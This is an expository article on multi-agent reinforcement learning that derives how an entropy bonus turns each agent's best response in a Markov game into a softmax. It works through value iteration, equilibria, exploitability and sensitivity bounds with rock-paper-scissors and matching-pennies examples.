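# Entropy-regularised policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning and their zero-temperature limit

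## Markov games, policies and value iteration

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Entropy regularisation is a common modification that gives each agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, scaled by a temperature τ. When τ is positive, each agent has exactly one best response to the others' behaviour, and that response changes smoothly as their behaviour changes. Neither property holds in general without the bonus. The zero-temperature limit is what the agents' behaviour and expected rewards approach as τ tends to 0, and it links the regularised problem, which is easier to handle, to the original one.

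The mathematical setting is the Markov game, also called the stochastic game. Shapley introduced it in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) proposed it as a basis for learning with more than one agent. The theory used at the time assumed a stationary environment, so it could treat a second agent only as a part of the environment with fixed behaviour.

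### The game and its values

A Markov game has n agents and a finite set of states. In each round, every agent i observes the current state s and picks an action aᵢ from a finite set without seeing what the others pick. The state and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determine each agent's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A reward t rounds ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current round, so at γ = 0.9 play lasts ten rounds on average.

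Littman's test case was soccer on a four-by-five grid. A state consists of the two players' positions and which of them has the ball. Each player picks one of four directions or stands still, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player who steps into the correct goal with the ball scores a point. A smaller example is repeated rock-paper-scissors, with reward 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It has a single state, which simplifies the arithmetic.

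A policy πᵢ gives, for each state, a probability distribution over agent i's actions, and πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability of action aᵢ in state s. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, not on the time step or earlier play. The set of all distributions over the actions is the simplex. For three actions, it is a triangle whose corners are the deterministic choices and whose interior contains the distributions that give every action some probability. π stands for the policies of all agents together, and π₋ᵢ for those of all agents except i.

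The value of a state to agent i is the expected discounted sum of its rewards when play starts there and all agents follow π:

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

The Q-value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) is the same sum, except that agent i takes action aᵢ in the first round and follows πᵢ afterwards. The others follow their policies throughout. Averaging the Q-values with weights πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the value of the state. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Some papers remove that factor by scaling the rewards. For example, Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* multiplies every reward by 1−β, where β is the discount factor.

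### One agent against fixed opponents

Suppose that every agent except i settles on a stationary policy and keeps it. Agent i can then average over what they will do:

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the joint actions a₋ᵢ of the others. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) use these averages to define Q-values in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. The averaged rewards and transitions depend only on the state and agent i's own action, so they define a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in an uncertain environment. Agent i therefore faces a single-agent problem in which the other agents are part of the environment.

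A best response is a policy that solves this problem, and it can do so from every state at once. Its values Vᵢ⋆ satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Vᵢ⋆(s) = max over aᵢ of [ r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ⋆(s′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′, and the expression in brackets is the optimal Q-value Qᵢ⋆(s, aᵢ). The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so value iteration starts with any guess for them, substitutes it into the right side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Littman describes this as treating the equals sign as an assignment.

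Value iteration works because the right-hand side of its update is a contraction, a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the bracketed terms differ by at most γd, because the transition probabilities sum to one. The maxima of those terms then also differ by at most γd, so repeating the update drives all guesses towards a single fixed point.

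Against an opponent who always plays rock, with γ = 0.9, paper wins 1 in every round. The optimal value is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the Q-values of rock, paper and scissors are 9, 10 and 8. Starting from a guess of 0, value iteration produces 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and the error after k steps is 10 × 0.9ᵏ. This matches the general bound that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) state in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, which is that the error after k steps is at most γᵏ times the initial error. They also state that the number of steps needed is at most 1/(1−γ) times the logarithm of the ratio of the initial error to the acceptable error. For an error of 0.01 in this example, the formula gives a limit of 70 steps, while 66 are enough.

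If an agent's opponents keep their policies fixed, the agent can respond optimally by choosing, in each state, an action with the highest optimal Q-value. A deterministic best response therefore always exists.

### Best responses and equilibria

The result of the last calculation depends on the opponent always playing rock. If the opponent always plays scissors, the best policy is to play rock, and if the opponent mixes the three actions equally, every policy has value 0. No policy is best against all three opponents, so an agent's policy can be called optimal only relative to the other agents' policies.

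In the soccer experiment, Littman trained players with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience and, in this version, kept no record of the opponent's actions. One player trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. It then won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written strategy. Littman next froze the player's policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it. The frozen player won none of roughly 5,500 games. A second player, which had trained against another learner of its own kind, won 76.3% against the hand-written strategy but also won no games against a challenger trained to beat it. Littman attributed both players' failure against their challengers largely to the deterministic policies that Q-learning produces, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

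For two agents with exactly opposed rewards there is a way out, which is to judge each policy by the opponent that does it the most harm; Shapley's version of value iteration puts this minimax criterion in place of the maximum. For games in general the usual answer is to give up on optimality for one agent and look for a set of policies that fit together. In a Nash equilibrium each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of stationary policies for which this holds from every state:

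Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ

Requiring a Nash equilibrium from every state rules out empty threats. Suppose agent 1 can enter a market or stay out. If it stays out, the game ends with payoffs of 0 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If it enters, agent 2 either fights, which gives both agents −1, or shares, which gives both 1, and the game ends. If agent 2 plans to fight, agent 1 does best to stay out, and agent 2 loses nothing by keeping its plan because it never has to carry it out. These policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium from the starting state. They are not Markov perfect, because after entry agent 2 would gain by sharing. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) explains the general difference between the two concepts by noting that a Nash equilibrium can rest on commitments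 in situations that play never reaches, and that such commitments are often unrealistic.

Every finite discounted Markov game has a Markov perfect equilibrium. Arlington Fink proved this in 1964, and Deng and colleagues give a newer proof based on adjusting an arbitrary set of policies. For each agent and state, they add to each action's probability any amount by which the action's Q-value exceeds the state's value, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of policies unchanged, and a set is unchanged exactly when it is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The proof does not show that repeating the adjustment leads to an equilibrium, whereas for a single agent the contraction argument established both existence and convergence.

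A Markov game can also have more than one equilibrium. If two agents earn 2 each when both go left, 1 each when both go right and nothing otherwise, both going left is an equilibrium and so is both going right. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that Markov games typically have several equilibria, which may differ a good deal in what each agent receives and in total welfare.

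Since computed policies are rarely exact equilibria, one also needs a measure of how far off they are. The common choice is exploitability, which Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, define as the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone:

exploitability(π) = max over i of [ (value of i's best response to π₋ᵢ) − (value of πᵢ against π₋ᵢ) ]

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For example, if agent 1 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, while agent 2 plays all three equally, both earn 0 on average. Agent 1 cannot improve, because every policy earns 0 against an equal mix. Agent 2 could switch to paper and earn 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round, or 2.5 in discounted total at γ = 0.9, so the exploitability is 2.5. Agent 1 is the exploitable player even though its policy is a best response.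 For stationary policies, the corresponding measure for Markov perfection is the largest gain over all starting states. If it is at most ε, the policies form what Deng and colleagues call an ε-approximate Markov perfect equilibrium.

### Why reward randomness

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) describes each agent's problem as one with a moving target, because when one agent revises its strategy, the others revise theirs in response. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns best responding, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock. The players cycle forever without approaching the only equilibrium, in which each plays all three moves with equal probability.

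Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that every finite one-shot game has a path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium. At each step, agents who are already best responding keep their strategies, and the others can switch to any strategy. The last step can be a jump straight to an equilibrium that someone must already have computed, so the path is useful for analysis rather than as a learning method.

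Part of the trouble is that a small change in one agent's policy can completely change the other's best response. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock with probability 0.34 and the other two actions with probability 0.33 each, the best response is to play paper every time. If the extra 0.01 moves from rock to scissors, the best response becomes to play rock every time.

An obvious thing to try is to pay the agents for not committing themselves so completely. The usual measure of how uncommitted a distribution p is comes from information theory, where it has the name Shannon entropy:

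H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The logarithm is natural, and an action with probability 0 contributes nothing to the entropy. A fair coin has entropy −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, about 0.693. Any deterministic policy has entropy 0. With m actions, the largest possible entropy is log m, reached when all actions are equally likely, so the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors has entropy log 3, about 1.099.

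Entropy regularisation adds τ H(πᵢ(· | s)) to agent i's reward at each visit to a state s. For τ > 0, the agent's best response is a softmax, in which the odds between two actions depend smoothly on the difference in their Q-values. The agent mixes almost evenly when τ is large and stays close to the highest Q-values when τ is small. Setting τ = 0 recovers the original game, with its discontinuous best responses and multiple equilibria. Agents that collect the entropy bonus give up some of the original game's reward. What do they gain from the bonus while τ is positive, and how much of that gain remains when τ returns to 0?

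## Why a linear objective has no stationary point inside the simplex

The bonus is easiest to appreciate after trying to find a best response without it. Fix the other agents' policies, and fix what agent i itself will do from the next round on. In a given state, each action a then has a Q-value Q(a) that is simply a number, and the agent's expected return is

f(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. The usual way to maximise a smooth function is to look for a point where its slope is zero. But f is linear, so its slope is the same at every policy. Either the slope is zero everywhere, and the choice of policy does not matter, or it is zero nowhere.

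### The gradient along the simplex

The derivative of f with respect to π(a) is Q(a), so the gradient is the list of Q-values, whatever the current policy. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the agent may be unable to improve even when the gradient is non-zero. Gemp (2024), in *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition*, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with 1 added to every payoff. Against an opponent who plays each action with equal probability, every action earns 1 on average, so the gradient is (1, 1, 1) and no change of policy increases the agent's expected payoff.

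Any change that keeps the probabilities summing to one has entries d(a) that sum to zero. Its effect on the return is Σ d(a) Q(a), and subtracting the same number from every Q-value leaves this sum unchanged. Subtracting the mean Q̄ gives the projected gradient, which is the part of the gradient that lies along the simplex:

g(a) = Q(a) − Q̄

In the shifted game, the projected gradient is (0, 0, 0), as expected. In general, it is zero only if all the actions have the same Q-value.

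For Q = (1, 0.5, 0), the mean is 0.5, so the projected gradient is (0.5, 0, −0.5) at every policy. The uniform policy has a return of 0.5. Adding 0.2 times the projected gradient gives (0.433, 0.333, 0.233), which has a return of 0.6, and a second step of the same size adds another 0.1. Continuing in this direction reduces the third probability to zero at (2/3, 1/3, 0), where the return is 5/6. The agent can then increase the return by moving probability from the second action to the first until it reaches (1, 0, 0), where the return is 1. It stops there because the boundary of the simplex prevents any further increase, although the projected gradient is still (0.5, 0, −0.5).

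### Corners and ties

To include the boundary in the calculation, attach a multiplier ν to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier μ(a) ≥ 0 to each constraint π(a) ≥ 0. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints, are then

Q(a) + μ(a) = ν for every action a

μ(a) π(a) = 0 for every action a

together with the constraints themselves. Since the objective and the constraints are all linear, a policy is optimal exactly when it has multipliers that satisfy these conditions.

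The second condition gives μ(a) = 0 for any action with positive probability, so the first gives that action a Q-value of ν. Every other action has a Q-value of ν − μ(a), which is no higher. So ν is the highest Q-value, and μ(a) is the amount by which action a falls short of it. For Q = (1, 0.5, 0), ν is 1 and the shortfalls are (0, 0.5, 1). The last two actions must have probability zero, which leaves only the corner (1, 0, 0). For Q = (1, 1, 0), only the third action falls short, so every split between the first two is optimal and the solutions form an edge of the triangle. With more actions, the optimal policies form the face of the simplex whose corners correspond to the best actions.

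A policy in the interior uses every action, so it can be optimal only if all the Q-values equal ν. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) state this as a lemma in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*: an interior strategy is a best response exactly when its projected gradient is zero. Their proof uses the same conditions and covers any payoff that is concave in the agent's own strategy, including linear payoffs.

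The lemma does not extend to the boundary. Gemp points to the prisoner's dilemma, where the gradient can be non-zero at the equilibrium in which both players defect. Suppose that, against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The projected gradient is then 0.5 for defecting and -0.5 for cooperating, but the agent already defects with probability 1 and cannot increase that probability.

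Gemp and colleagues (2023) also prove that an agent's gain from deviating is at most √2 times the length of its projected gradient. For Q = (1, 0.5, 0), this bound is exactly 1 both at the worst corner, (0, 0, 1), where the true gain is 1, and at the best corner, where the true gain is 0. The length of the projected gradient alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish a perfect policy from the worst one.

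### No formula, and a jump

If we ignore the boundary, setting the derivatives to zero for Q = (1, 0.5, 0) gives the equations 1 = ν, 0.5 = ν and 0 = ν. These contradict each other, and we can't solve them for the policy because it does not appear in them. When all the actions tie, the equations have a solution, but they still don't determine the policy.

Adding curvature to the objective can create a stationary point inside the simplex. Suppose we subtract a penalty of (c/2) Σ π(a)², which discourages the agent from concentrating its probability. The condition for an interior optimum becomes Q(a) − cπ(a) = ν, so π(a) = (Q(a) − ν)/c. With c = 3 and the same Q-values, the optimum is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). With c = 1, the formula gives the third action a probability of −1/6, so the optimum is on the boundary, at (3/4, 1/4, 0). An entropy bonus also curves the objective, but it keeps the optimum inside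 the simplex at every positive temperature.

*LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to a curved objective of this kind. Each agent is a language model that chooses how much weight to give the opinions of different groups of people, and its objective includes a quadratic penalty for mixing groups that contradict each other. The first-order conditions are linear equations in the weights. The solution is an interior equilibrium if all the weights are positive; otherwise, none exists.

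Without curvature, the best response also jumps wherever the two highest Q-values cross, which is why it switched from paper to rock in the earlier example. If the second Q-value rises from 0.99 to 1.01 while the others stay at 1 and 0, the best response switches from the first action to the second, and at exactly 1 every point on the edge between them is a best response. The best achievable return only rises from 1 to 1.01. This is why small errors in Q-values are fairly harmless to a single agent. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the one that is best. In a game the errors matter more, because the other agents respond to the policy itself.

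Ties also complicate the theory, because a best response can be a set of policies instead of a single one. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) reports that Fink's original proof that equilibria exist relied on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps whose outputs are sets.

One might hope to escape the boundary by describing the policy differently. A common choice in practice is to make π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)), where the parameters θ(a) can be any real numbers. No constraints remain, but Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, note that the agent reaches a deterministic optimum only by sending the parameters to infinity. In a single state, the slope with respect to θ(a) is

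π(a) (Q(a) − f(π))

Every π(a) is positive, so the slopes are all zero only if all actions have the same value. They become very small near any corner, good or bad. With Q = (1, 0.5, 0), the slopes are about (0.0074, −0.0025, −0.0050) at the nearly optimal policy (0.99, 0.005, 0.005). They are just as small at the nearly worst policy (0.005, 0.005, 0.99), about (0.0050, 0.0025, −0.0074). Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on these parameters still converges to the optimum if the steps are small enough and play can start in any state, but they conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow. The softmax here only parameterises the policy, and it leaves the objective without a maximum at any finite θ.

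### The whole sequential problem

So far the agent has been choosing in one state, with its behaviour everywhere else fixed. The return is not linear in the full policy, because what the agent does in one state affects how often it visits the others. Agarwal and colleagues give a small example in which the agent earns 1 only if it goes right in a first state and then up in a second. If it takes these actions with probabilities x and y, its return is xy, ignoring discounting. The policy with x = y = 3/4 earns 9/16, and the one with x = y = 1/4 earns 1/16. The policy halfway between them earns 1/4, which is less than their average of 5/16, so the return is not concave either.

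The conclusion about interior stationary points survives anyway. The derivative of the return with respect to π(a | s) is

d(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted frequency with which the agent visits state s, scaled so that the frequencies sum to one. At an interior stationary point, then, the actions must tie in every state that the agent visits. An identity called the performance difference lemma expresses the gain from switching to any other policy as a weighted sum of the differences Q(s, a) − V(s), all computed under the old policy. If every action ties, these differences are all zero, and so is the gain. An interior stationary point thus exists only when nothing the agent does makes any difference to its return.

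A change of variables makes the sequential problem linear again. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in terms of the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of each pair of state and action:

ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is Σ r(s, a) ω(s, a) / (1 − γ), which is linear in ω. The frequencies cannot be arbitrary, since the agent has to get to a state before it can act there. If play starts in state s with probability ρ(s), they must satisfy

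Σₐ ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ω(s′, a′)

for every state s, where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the total frequency of state s. The right side adds up the two ways of being there, by starting in it or by arriving from elsewhere. These equations and the condition ω ≥ 0 are all linear, so finding the best ω is a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Dividing ω(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy, and in states with zero frequency any choice will do.

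In the example, without discounting, the agent goes right with frequency x and up with frequency xy. The possible pairs of frequencies fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the return is the second coordinate. The two earlier policies are the points (3/4, 9/16) and (1/4, 1/16). Their midpoint is (1/2, 5/16), and its return is the average of theirs. The policy that produces this midpoint goes right with probability 1/2 but up with probability 5/8, because three quarters of the visits to the second state come from the policy that is more likely to go up.

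The feasible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and a linear function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. If a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a blend of two others, neither could use actions the policy never takes, so both would have to equal it. Conversely, every corner is the unique optimum for some reward function, and every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the same result for long-run average costs. For problems with a fixed number of rounds, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time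 Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that a feasible occupancy measure within ε of the best return yields a policy within ε of the best, and vice versa.

In a Markov game, the linear programme describes one agent's best response, with the others' policies built into the rewards and transition probabilities. It does not extend to all agents at once. In their work on convex Markov games, Gemp and colleagues plot the joint occupancy measures of a two-player game in which both players use the same policy, and the midpoint between two feasible points is not feasible.

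### Interior equilibria

If an agent's best response is normally a corner, it may seem odd that the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is in the interior. Matching pennies shows how this happens with just two actions. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's Q-values are

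Q₁(heads) = 2q − 1 and Q₁(tails) = 1 − 2q

Their mean is zero, so they are also the projected gradient. This gradient does not depend on p and is zero only at q = 1/2. Player 1's first-order condition therefore determines player 2's mix but does not constrain player 1's own. Player 2's condition likewise gives p = 1/2.

The equilibrium is the point where both conditions hold, and each player is indifferent there. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player facing an equal mix earns 0 whatever it does, and a lopsided mix fails only because the opponent can exploit it. At the equilibrium, player 1's own objective gives it no reason to prefer an equal mix. Strangely, raising player 1's reward for matching on heads would therefore change player 2's equilibrium mix but not player 1's.

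When an agent's opponents are fixed, its linear objective has no stationary point inside the simplex unless all its actions have the same expected payoff. In a game, the opponents' policies can make these payoffs equal. The lemma of Gemp, Marris and Piliouras then applies to each player separately, and a joint policy in which every player's policy is in the interior of the simplex is an equilibrium exactly when all the projected gradients are zero.

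### First-order points and Nash equilibria

To cover equilibria on the boundary as well, one can ask for something weaker than a zero gradient, namely that no permitted change has a positive slope. A joint policy π is first-order stationary if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

Σ (∂Vᵢ/∂πᵢ(a | s)) (π′ᵢ(a | s) − πᵢ(a | s)) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over states and agent i's actions, and Vᵢ is its expected return from the starting distribution. In a single state this says that no policy earns more than πᵢ against the given Q-values, which is just the definition of a best response. With several states it could in principle be much weaker, since a function that is not concave can have stationary points that are far from its maximum.

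Under one assumption, first-order stationarity is no weaker than Nash equilibrium. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) and *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) both prove that the first-order stationary policies of a Markov game are exactly its Nash equilibria. Barakat and colleagues extend this equivalence to convex Markov games and a somewhat broader class. In a convex Markov game, an agent's utility can be any concave function of its occupancy measure, such as one that rewards visiting all states evenly or imitating an expert. Their proof first uses concavity to bound the gain from a deviation by the gain in an ordinary problem with a suitable linear reward. It then applies a single-agent result of Agarwal and colleagues, which bounds the gain in that ordinary problem by a constant times the largest slope in any permitted direction. An agent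 therefore cannot gain by deviating if no slope is positive.

The assumption is that every policy visits every state with positive frequency, which is true if play can start in any state. The example with return xy shows why this matters. At x = y = 0 both slopes are zero, so the policy is stationary, but it earns 0 when it could earn 1. The agent gains nothing by changing how it acts in the second state because it never goes there, and it gains nothing by going there because it would act badly. If play sometimes starts in the second state, the slope in y becomes positive and this stationary point disappears.

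For approximate solutions, the constant that multiplies the slope to bound an agent's gain from deviating also matters. Barakat and colleagues show that this constant is at most 1/(1 − γ) divided by the smallest starting probability of any state. With γ = 0.9 and ten equally likely starting states, that limit is 100, so a slope of up to 0.01 guarantees only that no agent can gain more than 1 by deviating.

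They also use the equivalence to give a new proof that equilibria exist. Like Deng and colleagues, they apply Brouwer's theorem to a continuous map on policies. In their map, each agent takes a small step along its gradient and then moves to the nearest valid policy, and the fixed points are the stationary policies.

Repeated gradient steps need not lead to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, let X = 2p − 1 and Y = 2q − 1, where p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1 earns XY and player 2 earns −XY. If both take a gradient step of size h in these variables, (X, Y) becomes (X + hY, Y − hX), and X² + Y² grows by a factor of 1 + h². The players circle the equilibrium, moving further from it with every step, until they reach the boundary.

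## How an entropy bonus turns the best response into a softmax

Adding the entropy bonus to the agent's linear objective in a single state gives

F(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π) = Σ π(a) [Q(a) − τ log π(a)]

where τ is positive and the Q-values are still fixed numbers. In the second form, each action earns its Q-value plus a bonus of τ log(1/π(a)), which is larger the less often the agent takes it. An action with probability 1 earns no bonus, and an action with probability 0.01 earns about 4.6τ.

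### Solving for the policy

Attach a multiplier ν to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and leave aside for now the constraint that they cannot be negative. The derivative of −τπ(a) log π(a) is −τ log π(a) − τ, so a stationary point must satisfy

Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ = ν for every action a

Without the bonus, these equations contradicted each other unless all the actions tied. Now each equation contains its own unknown probability, which can make up the difference. Solving for that probability gives

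log π(a) = Q(a)/τ − 1 − ν/τ

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) × exp(−1 − ν/τ)

The last factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities sum to one, it must be 1/Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/τ) is the sum over all actions b. The solution is the softmax policy, written σ from here on:

σ(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z

Every σ(a) is positive, so the constraint left aside holds automatically.

The odds of choosing action a over action b are exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ). A Q-value difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 at τ = 1 and 148 to 1 at τ = 0.1. Adding a constant to every Q-value doesn't change the policy, but doubling every Q-value has the same effect as halving τ, so a temperature means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

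The explicit formula requires the original objective to be linear in the player's own probabilities. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) studies risk-averse players, whose payoffs are not linear in this way. The entropy bonus still keeps their best responses in the interior, but the quantity that replaces Q(a) depends on π. The softmax formula therefore has π on both sides and must be solved as an equation.

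### Why the optimum is interior and unique

We still have to check that no policy on the boundary does better. Take Q = (1, 0.5, 0) and τ = 0.1, and suppose the agent always plays the first action. If it moves a small probability ε to the third action, expected Q falls by ε and entropy rises by about ε log(1/ε) + ε. With ε = 0.001, expected Q falls by 0.001, while the entropy bonus (τ times the entropy) rises by about 0.00079. With ε = 0.0001, expected Q falls by 0.0001 and the bonus rises by about 0.000102, so the move increases the regularised objective.

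The same argument applies to any policy that gives some action zero probability. Moving probability ε to that action lowers the objective by at most Cε for some constant C, including the change in entropy from the action that loses probability, before we count the new action's entropy bonus. That bonus is τε log(1/ε), which exceeds Cε when ε < exp(−C/τ). This threshold shrinks as the temperature τ falls, but it is positive for every τ > 0.

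The optimum is unique because entropy is strictly concave (the second derivative of −p log p is −1/p, which is negative). If two different policies were both optimal, the policy halfway between them would have the average of their expected Q-values and more than the average of their entropies, so it would have a higher objective value than either.

There is also a shorter proof of both facts. The softmax formula rearranges to Q(a) = τ log Z + τ log σ(a). Substituting this into F gives

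F(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/σ(a))

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from σ, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are the same. So σ is the only maximiser, and τ log Z is the maximum. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* as the Gibbs variational principle, one of its usual names. At τ = 1, the softmax policy in the example scores 1.680, the uniform policy scores 1.599, and always playing the best action scores 1.

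### The soft value and two bounds

The maximum of F is the soft value:

S = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

Under the softmax policy, each action's Q-value and bonus add up to the same total, S. For Q = (1, 0.5, 0) at τ = 1, the sums are 1 + 0.680, 0.5 + 1.180 and 0 + 1.680, which all equal 1.680.

Let M be the highest Q-value and |A| the number of actions. The sum inside the logarithm includes exp(M/τ), and none of its |A| terms is larger than that. It therefore lies between exp(M/τ) and |A| exp(M/τ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

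M ≤ S ≤ M + τ log|A|

The upper limit is exact when all the actions tie, because a uniform policy then collects the full entropy bonus at no cost.

The soft value includes the bonus, so it does not show how much of the original reward the agent gives up. For that, note that S is the expected Q-value of σ plus τH(σ), and that S is at least M. Hence

M − Σ σ(a) Q(a) ≤ τ H(σ) ≤ τ log|A|

The softmax policy therefore loses at most τ log|A| in expected Q. For Q = (1, 0.5, 0), the figures are:

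| τ | Softmax policy | Loss in expected Q | S − M | τ log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.350, 0.333, 0.317) | 0.483 | 10.494 | 10.986 |
| 1 | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | 0.340 | 0.680 | 1.099 |
| 0.1 | (0.993, 0.007, 0.00005) | 0.0034 | 0.0007 | 0.110 |

At τ = 10 the bound on the loss is useless, since even the worst action loses only 1. At τ = 0.1 the actual loss is about 3% of the bound. As τ falls, the loss here shrinks much faster than the bound, which is proportional to τ. An action whose Q-value is g below the best has probability at most exp(−g/τ), so it adds at most g exp(−g/τ) to the loss.

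The bound is much tighter when there are many mediocre actions. Suppose that τ = 1, one action has a Q-value of 6.91 (the logarithm of 1,000), and 1,000 others have a Q-value of 0. The best action then has the same weight as all the others together, so the agent plays it half the time and loses 3.45 on average, which is half the bound. With even more actions and a well-chosen gap, the ratio of the loss to the bound can get arbitrarily close to 1.

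Both results concern averages. In a single round, the agent may still pick the worst action, however low the temperature. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proves that any rule that never picks an action more than a fixed amount below the best must sometimes change probabilities by an unbounded ratio when the Q-values change slightly. Such a rule must give some actions zero probability, and the ratio of a positive probability to zero is unbounded.

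With the bonus, the projected gradient of F is zero only at σ, which makes it a reliable test of a policy. Gangwani and Sinha's bound for their games also applies here, so an interior policy loses at most √2 times the length of this gradient, plus τ log|A|, in the original objective.

### Sensitivity to the Q-values

Differentiating the softmax formula shows how the policy responds to a change in the Q-values:

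∂σ(a)/∂Q(a) = σ(a) (1 − σ(a)) / τ

∂σ(a)/∂Q(b) = −σ(a) σ(b) / τ for b ≠ a

Both derivatives have τ in the denominator, so lowering the temperature makes the policy more sensitive. In the earlier example, the second Q-value rises from 0.99 to 1.01 while the others stay at 1 and 0. At τ = 0.1, this raises the second action's probability only from 0.475 to 0.525. At τ = 0.01 the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and at τ = 0.001 it rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995, which is almost the original jump from 0 to 1.

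Akbaş and colleagues prove a bound in the form usually needed for games. If no Q-value changes by more than d, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most d/τ. Because adding a constant to every Q-value doesn't change the probabilities, they can tighten this bound to the difference between the largest and smallest change in Q, divided by 2τ. In the example at τ = 0.1, the tighter bound is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, and the actual total is 0.0999.

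If changes in the softmax's inputs and outputs are measured in the same ℓp norm, its Lipschitz constant is 1/(2τ). Nair (2025) proves this in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* for all ℓp norms, including Euclidean length and the largest single change, and shows that no smaller constant works. Many earlier papers had used 1/τ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a short proof for Euclidean length. The softmax's greatest sensitivity is 1/τ times the largest variance that the entries of a unit-length vector can have under the probabilities σ. Two entries of such a vector differ by at most √2, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the variance is at most 1/2 and the sensitivity at most 1/(2τ).

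The derivative of the soft value with respect to Q(a) is σ(a), and these derivatives sum to one. If no Q-value changes by more than d, the soft value therefore changes by at most d at any temperature, so it doesn't become more sensitive as τ falls.

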